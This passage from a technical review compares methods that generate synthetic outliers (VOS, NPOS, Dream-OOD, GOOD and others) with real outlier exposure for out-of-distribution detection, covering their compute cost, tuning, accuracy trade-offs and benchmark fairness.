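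HamOS needs more computation per outlier, since every small step in its Markov chain requires the gradient of the potential energy. But computing that gradient doesn't involve the main network, because it depends only on the distances and directions from the current point to its k-th nearest neighbours in two classes. Li and Zhang report that HamOS takes a comparable amount of time to VOS and NPOS, and less than NPOS on ImageNet-1K.

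The number of passes through the data can affect training time far more than the outliers do. Du and colleagues' 8.4 hours presumably covers about 100 passes, so the 500 passes used to train NPOS from random weights would take about 42 hours.

### The price of 100,000 images

Du and colleagues report that generating Dream-OOD's 100,000 images took 10.1 hours, or 0.36 seconds per image. At 3 seconds per image, it would take about 83 hours on one processor.

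The two figures agree if about eight cards ran in parallel, because 10.1 hours on eight cards is 80.8 card-hours, or 2.9 seconds per image. Du and colleagues name the card, again the RTX 2080 Ti, but don't say how many they used. Eight is a reasonable guess, since the NPOS experiments came from the same group. If every stage used eight, the full 26.8 hours would be about 214 card-hours.

Liao and colleagues give lower figures, with a total of 16.7 hours each for BOOD and Dream-OOD. Generating the images took 7.5 hours and training the classifier took 8.5, while choosing the vectors took only 0.1 hours for BOOD and 0.05 for Dream-OOD. The figures differ most for the image encoder, which took 0.6 hours according to Liao and colleagues and 8.2 according to Du and colleagues. Liao and colleagues may have timed it on CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller.

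Training on the outlier images seems to add surprisingly little time. Unlike virtual outliers, they pass through the whole network, and adding 100,000 of them to the roughly 130,000 photographs in ImageNet-100 nearly doubles the training set. Yet Du and colleagues' training time rose only from 8.2 to 8.5 hours. Perhaps the outliers were used in only part of the training, or only in small batches.

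For CIFAR-100, the generated images take up about 11.7 GB, or 117 kB each. Shrunk to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels, they would take up 0.3 GB without compression. But keeping the originals lets researchers try another way of resizing, and Doorenbos and colleagues found that resizing greatly affects detection.

BOOD's vectors occupy 7.32 MB, the size of 2,500 vectors of 768 numbers. BOOD selects 5% of CIFAR-100's training images, which is also 2,500, so it must make about 40 images from each vector. Dream-OOD's vectors occupy 2.9 GB, which corresponds to about a million vectors, or ten for every generated image.

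### Making fewer images

GOOD needs fewer images than Dream-OOD, but each one takes longer. Gao and colleagues report that a guided image takes about 5.7 times as long as an unguided one. Much of the extra time probably goes into computing gradients through both the classifier and the diffusion model. They saved some time by leaving out an optional procedure that repeats each denoising step. Their 23,000 images take as long as 131,000 unguided ones, so GOOD does about 1.3 times as much generation work as Dream-OOD.

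Gao and colleagues say GOOD needs about as much total computation as earlier methods, or even less, because it makes only about a fifth as many images. Each image takes much longer to generate, so any saving has to come from not training an image encoder. By Du and colleagues' timings, GOOD saves 8.2 hours on the encoder and takes about 3 hours longer to generate images. By Liao and colleagues' timings, it saves 0.6 hours and takes 2.3 hours longer, so the claim depends on which encoder time is right. GOOD also starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it for 50 passes on ImageNet-100, half as many as Dream-OOD's full training.

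The 128-pixel diffusion model that worked better for CIFAR-100 also needs only about a tenth of the computing that the 512-pixel one does.

NCIS needs a lot of computation before it generates anything, because it fits vectors to the training images through the diffusion model. Gao and colleagues report that this step takes up to 13 hours on eight A100s, or 104 GPU-hours, and A100s are much faster than the GPUs used for Dream-OOD. NCIS also has to train its model of the classes after this step.

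OAL is at the other extreme, with only 300 outliers. Generating them would take 15 minutes on one processor, at 3 seconds each. Nearly all the time saved comes from generating so few, since skipping the decoder removes only one operation after dozens of denoising steps. Each outlier is 64 numbers, so all 300 fit in less than 80 kB. OAL also avoids training an image encoder, but its distillation adds work to training.

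All these methods also rely on a generator that someone else paid to train. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on five billion pairs of images and captions.

### Tuning

With diffusion methods, a setting that affects the images takes longer to tune than one that affects only the training. Du and colleagues tried six noise levels on ImageNet-100. If they generated the full set of images each time, generation and retraining took 18.6 hours per level and about 112 hours for all six, four times as long as the final method. Testing a new loss weight takes only the 8.5 hours of retraining, but a weight chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Du and colleagues used 1.0 for ImageNet-100 and 2.5 for CIFAR-100.

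NPOS has short runs but many settings to tune. *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* reports tests of 38 values across seven settings, not counting the loss weight. The final model takes one run of 30.8 minutes, but at that rate the tests would take up to 20 hours.

Some settings affect FPR95 a lot. With 600 candidates around each starting point, it was 19.3%. It fell to 5.8% with 1,000 and rose to 10.6% with 1,400. Adding the outliers after 15 of the 20 passes instead of 10 raised FPR95 to 16.2%. Over five repeated runs, the mean was 7.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the headline 5.8% is better than the chosen settings give on average.

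HamOS has seven settings of its own, including the length and number of its steps and how many neighbouring classes each class is paired with. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that BOOD may be hard to tune and suggest finding a way to choose the number of extra steps automatically. GOOD avoids a search for the best steering strength by using a mixture, with 25 combinations for energy and seven values for k-NN distance, but it still has a loss weight to set.

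Tuning also needs outliers to test against. If these are real, someone has to collect at least a small set, even for a method meant to avoid collecting them. VOS used noisy versions of known images instead.

### Accuracy on the known classes

A small loss of accuracy can matter a lot because it applies to all familiar inputs. In Du and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, NPOS reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 85.4%. Over a million familiar photographs, that would add more than 20,000 wrong labels.

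Li and Zhang found similar drops in accuracy when they fine-tuned classifiers. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.7% with VOS and 74.5% with NPOS, but only to 76.1% with HamOS, which has a separate classification layer. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy was 69.9% after NPOS, compared with 76.3% after VOS and 76.1% after HamOS.

The loss weight controls part of this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues raised GOOD's weight, detection improved but accuracy gradually fell, so they chose a weight that balanced the two. In the OAL paper, Gao and colleagues found that VOS lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 76.2% to 74.0%, and they added distillation to prevent such losses. OAL's accuracy was 76.9%, slightly above the plain classifier's. Another option is to predict labels with the original classifier and use the retrained one only to detect outliers, but every input must then pass through both networks.

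### People's time

Neither Du and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues include the time people would need to check the generated images. Looking at 100,000 images for two seconds each would take one person about 56 hours, longer than either paper's whole pipeline. Checking a random 1,000 would take about half an hour. If 100 of those belonged to a known class, the share among all 100,000 would probably be between 8% and 12%. Checking a sample can show that the noise level is too low, but it doesn't remove the mistakes from the full set. An automatic check like SynOE-OD's second detector can remove many of them, but this means running another model on every image. People can't check virtual outliers by eye because they are points in feature space, not images.

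Real outliers don't have to be generated, but training on them takes about as long as training on the same number of generated images. Du and colleagues call collecting and cleaning real outliers labour-intensive but don't estimate the hours. For CIFAR-100, they compared Dream-OOD with a ready-made set of 300,000 real images. Checking that many, again at two seconds each, would take about 167 hours.

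Checking an outlier collection for known classes is much quicker when the images are labelled, because a person can accept or reject a whole class by its name. Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet classes for their CIFAR outliers, which would take about 13 hours to check at a minute per name. This method needs an existing collection with reliable labels, which is unlikely to be available for rare machine faults. The same collection can be used for many classifiers, but someone has to check it again whenever the list of known classes changes.

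## Can synthetic outliers replace real ones?

Collecting and checking real outliers takes so much work that synthetic ones would be worth using even if detectors trained on them caught slightly fewer out-of-distribution inputs. How the two compare depends on which real outliers a researcher picks and on the test data.

### The case for replacement

Virtual outliers raised the AUROC of VOS's everyday-object detector from 83.7% to 88.7%, without the need to collect outlier images. Real OpenImages photographs raised it to 90.2%, so the virtual outliers achieved about three quarters of that improvement. The two versions of the detector also trained with different losses, and the one with real photographs used outlier exposure's penalty on the class probabilities.

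Li and Zhang, who proposed HamOS, argue that training on real outliers requires a large pool of good ones, whereas a sampler can produce outliers at many distances from the known classes. *VMF-GOS* adds that large external datasets are often too expensive to acquire or too sensitive to use. It reports outperforming methods trained on real outliers on long-tailed CIFAR. That benchmark may suit virtual outliers unusually well, because the method makes as many for a rare class as for a common one.

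### Both kinds on one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested VOS, NPOS and outlier exposure on the same datasets, with a ResNet-18 and three training runs for each method. The real outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes when CIFAR was the known data. For ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, they came from the other 800 classes. The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
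|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| Plain classifier, energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 | 80.9 / 81.3 | 82.5 / 91.0 |
| NPOS | 89.8 / 94.1 | 78.4 / 82.3 | 79.4 / 94.5 |
| Outlier exposure, real images | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 |

(The far-OOD figures for NPOS on CIFAR are averages of results for single test sets, which Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, list.)

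Real outliers gave the best near-OOD detection on all three datasets. On far-OOD images, they were best only on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-200 using them was worse than using no outliers.

VOS performs almost the same as the energy score of a plain classifier. Five of its six AUROCs are within 0.4 points of the energy score's, and the sixth is 1.6 points higher. Its much larger gains in object detection did not carry over to these classifiers.

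NPOS had the highest far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 of any method in the main comparison, 5.5 points above outlier exposure. However, it was only 1.3 points better than a post-hoc detector, k-NN distance on a plain classifier, which reached 93.2%. On the near-OOD images, NPOS was about four points worse than plain softmax.

Zhang and colleagues have no such results for all of ImageNet-1K because they lacked both a suitable set of real outliers for it and the computing power to train VOS or NPOS on it.

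### Different classes from the same source

The training outliers and the test outliers have no classes in common. In the CIFAR experiments, however, the training outliers come from ImageNet, as does TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The other near-OOD test set is CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, and vice versa. Both CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

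Wan and colleagues report each test set separately. Their figures for VOS and NPOS average to Zhang and colleagues' results, so they probably describe the same training runs and are not an independent repeat. These are the near-OOD FPR95s:

| Known data | Test outliers | VOS | NPOS | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 61.6 | 35.7 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 52.5 | 29.6 | 3.0 |
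| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 59.2 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 51.9 | 54.2 | 0.2 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the classifier trained on real outliers accepted 0.2% of the TinyImageNet photographs but 61.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, although both sets show unfamiliar objects. The classifier had probably learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs, perhaps from their sharpness or compression, and to reject them regardless of what they showed.

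The content of the outliers may also matter. Zhang and colleagues removed ImageNet classes related to either CIFAR dataset from the training outliers. The remaining outliers therefore included few classes similar to CIFAR-10's, such as cats and trucks, but may have included many similar to TinyImageNet's.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the advantage of real outliers over VOS comes entirely from TinyImageNet, since VOS did slightly better on CIFAR-10 images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, NPOS matched real outliers on CIFAR-100 images by FPR95, but its AUROC was lower (88.6% compared with 90.5%). NPOS also clearly beat VOS on those images, but it lost to VOS on both near-OOD sets when CIFAR-100 was the known data, so neither sampler is reliably better.

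ImageNet-200 is a fairer test of real outliers because the known images and the training outliers both come from ImageNet. A classifier can't tell them apart by source and must rely on their content. Here, real outliers raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points over plain softmax.

### How much does closeness to the test explain?

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, studied why outlier exposure works well on small benchmarks and poorly on large ones. When they used 300,000 random web images as outliers for CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six far-OOD test sets rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, as did CIFAR-10, so a difference in source between the known images and the outliers can't explain this gain.

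They then trained larger classifiers with two other sets of real outliers: scenes from Places, and YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million photographs from the web. The known data were ImageNet-1K or some of the species or models in a specialised dataset. The table gives AUROC on the easier and then the harder unfamiliar classes:

| Known data | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
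| ImageNet-1K | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Real outliers helped only when the known data was ImageNet-1K and the outliers were scenes. In every other combination they made detection worse, sometimes by more than 10 points. The larger, more varied collection of outliers hurt detection even more than the scenes did. A photograph of a street has little to do with the difference between two species of sparrow.

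To explain the contrast, Wang and colleagues measured how close each set of training outliers was to the test outliers. They scaled all features to length 1 and computed

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(z_i, a_{ij})$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the features of the test outliers and $a_{ij}$ is the j-th nearest training outlier to $z_i$. The result is the average distance from a test outlier to its m nearest training outliers. AUROC fell as this distance grew, on both small and large benchmarks. A second measure, which compares the two sets of features as whole distributions, gave the same result.

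Wang and colleagues also searched the known images and the training outliers together for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. The neighbours of unfamiliar images were training outliers on the small benchmarks, but often weren't on the large ones. They conclude that much of outlier exposure's success comes from this overlap between training outliers and unfamiliar test images, and that it is hard to find outliers that cover everything a large classifier might be given.

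The evidence is a correlation across datasets, which also differ in how easy they are to detect, but it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that real outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them. Wang and colleagues didn't test VOS or NPOS, but the same distance could be computed for virtual outliers, since it needs only feature vectors. That would show whether a sampler covers the test outliers better or worse than a collection of photographs.

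### House numbers as training outliers

Lee and colleagues had run a simpler test in their original paper on the GAN method. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with real house numbers as outliers, and a house-number classifier with real CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Each cell gives the percentage of outliers rejected when 95% of the known images pass, first without training outliers and then with them:

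| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier | House-number classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the training outliers | 13.7 / 99.8 | 47.4 / 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 13.6 / 9.9 | 49.0 / 100.0 |
| LSUN scenes | 14.0 / 10.5 | 46.3 / 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8 / 3.3 | 56.1 / 100.0 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly, but became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. House numbers differ so obviously from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles that a classifier can reject them without learning the boundaries of its own classes. The house-number classifier learned a more general rule, perhaps because CIFAR-10 contains so many colours, shapes and backgrounds that the easiest way to reject all of it is to reject anything that isn't a house number.

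With the GAN's synthetic outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 39.1% of LSUN scenes, far more than with real house numbers, but only 25.4% of the house numbers in the test. (Tuning with outliers from each test dataset probably flatters the GAN.)

Results are equally mixed in other experiments where only the outliers changed. Mirzaei and colleagues' edited X-rays beat ordinary ImageNet photographs, but real photographs beat Lunardi and colleagues' rotated images, and real text beat Abbas and colleagues' generated text on near-OOD topics. The better outliers were usually those that more closely resembled the test data, whether real or generated.

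### Getting more out of real outliers

Outlier exposure has also improved since 2018, so a synthetic method that matches the original version may still be behind. Wan and colleagues changed the target that the classifier learns for outliers. Outlier exposure asks for equal probabilities on a school bus, although a school bus has much more in common with a truck than with a cat. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), instead uses a softened version of the classifier's own prediction:

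$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x')/T\big)$$

Here f(x′) is the vector of class outputs for an outlier, and T is a learned number that is at least 1. If the outputs for truck, car and cat are 4, 2 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With T = 2, the target q becomes about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are closer together, but truck is still the most likely class. One part of the loss pulls q towards equal probabilities, and another pulls the classifier's prediction towards q.

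With the same real outliers, this raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 86.0%, higher than VOS or NPOS. On ImageNet-200 it gained about one point on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but remained more than five points behind NPOS on far-OOD images. Wan and colleagues expect less benefit when the outliers have little in common with the known classes. The formula does not require real outliers, but Wan and colleagues did not try it with outliers made from the known data alone. They did apply it to outliers that other methods make by altering real ones or blending them with known images, and detection generally improved.

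Real outliers can also serve as raw material for synthetic ones. Two earlier methods in Wan and colleagues' comparison, DOE and DAL, start from real outliers and alter them to make them harder for the current classifier. DAL, for example, searches within a limited distance of the real outliers for the cases that the classifier handles worst. These are the FPR95s with CIFAR-100 as the known data:

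| Test outliers | Outlier exposure | DOE | DAL | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 59.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.2 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.3 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| House numbers | 51.8 | 20.3 | 12.4 | 24.7 |
| Textures | 55.8 | 50.3 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Places365 | 58.3 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 |

Altering the outliers greatly improved detection of house numbers but worsened it on both near-OOD sets and on handwritten digits. A classifier trained this way depends less on the exact appearance of its training outliers, which may be why its near-perfect result on TinyImageNet got worse. None of the four methods improved detection of CIFAR-10 images much. On ImageNet-200, DOE and DAL changed the average FPR95 by less than three points in either direction.

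### Outside data in the pre-trained model

Methods that generate outliers are often presented as needing no outside data, which is true of a GAN, VOS or NPOS when all the networks train from random weights on the known images. Dream-OOD and its successors, however, depend on outside data through Stable Diffusion, which learned from billions of captioned images. NPOS's best results also depended on outside data, through CLIP's earlier training on captioned images from the web.

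Outside data can improve detection without any training outliers. Zhang and colleagues compared three ImageNet-1K classifiers with the same transformer architecture. The first was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The second, CLIP, matched each image to the class names without further training. The third used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection, and added a single new layer to predict the classes. Compared with the first classifier, CLIP was substantially better on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD images, while the DINOv2 classifier was better on both. When a method combines a network pretrained on outside data with synthetic outliers, part of its success may come from the network.

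Whether it matters that a generator was trained on real images depends on why someone wants to avoid real outliers. For an engineer who wants to save time, it doesn't matter, because Stable Diffusion can be downloaded already trained. If the concern is privacy or offensive content, using a model trained on web images doesn't remove the problem, because someone still had to gather those images. And if the aim is to learn whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar inputs from its own classes alone, outliers from a generator trained on most common objects can't test that.

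The generator's training data also complicates the tests. SynOE-OD removes the names of test objects from its list of prompts for street scenes, which controls what the detector trains on. But the generator may still have learned from pictures of those objects, and its other images may contain similar shapes and materials. A fairer baseline would be outlier exposure with real images from the generator's training collection. If those worked as well as the generated images, the benefit would come from access to the collection and not from the synthesis.

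### Which comparisons are fair?

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and the same real outliers, Wan and colleagues got a far-OOD AUROC of 81.4% with a ResNet-18 and 88.9% with a WideResNet, a difference of 7.5 points. On the same images, VOS, NPOS and outlier exposure differ by less than one point. Researchers who test their own method on one network and copy older results from another can therefore mistake the effect of the network for a large improvement from their method.

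Differences in the loss for known images cause a similar problem. NPOS uses a compact loss as well as synthetic outliers, so a better baseline for it is CIDER, which uses such a loss without outliers. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, CIDER was slightly better than NPOS on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 90.7% on near images and 94.7% on far ones. It was worse than NPOS on CIFAR-100, with 73.1% and 80.5%. On ImageNet-200, NPOS was 3.8 points better than CIDER on far images and 1.2 points worse on near ones.

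Tuning on outliers that resemble the test outliers can make a method look far better than it is. Kong and Ramanan's feature-space GAN reached 97.3% when the outliers used to choose the discriminator came from the same four CIFAR-10 classes as the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the method's settings using outliers from classes that were not in the test. With all of CIFAR-10 as the known data, its AUROC was 53.7% on near images and 54.6% on far ones, barely better than guessing. The known classes and the networks also differed, but a drop this large suggests that the method depends on validation outliers that resemble the test ones.

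Even benchmark designers can miss overlaps between training and test outliers. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the two sets shared some classes, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

Detectors can also score well on a test set by picking up image artefacts. Zhang and colleagues left out a popular resized version of LSUN because its images contain obvious artefacts that make them easy to detect. Wang and colleagues' small benchmark includes it, as do several of the tests that the inventors of synthetic methods chose. An average over such sets may favour detectors trained on outliers that happen to share the artefacts.

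The comparison of VOS with outlier exposure on ImageNet-200 is the least affected by these problems. Both methods used a ResNet-18 with an ordinary classification loss, the validation outliers shared no classes with the test data, and the real outliers came from the same source as the known images. Outlier exposure had an AUROC 2.3 points higher than VOS on near-OOD images, while VOS was 2.0 points higher on far-OOD images. Both methods stayed within 1.5 points of a plain classifier with the softmax score.

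One difference remains even in this comparison. VOS normally scores images by energy, while outlier exposure normally uses maximum softmax probability. When Wan and colleagues switched outlier exposure to the energy score on CIFAR-100, far-OOD AUROC rose from 81.4% to 84.1% without changing the training. The choice of score could therefore explain all of VOS's advantage on far-OOD images.
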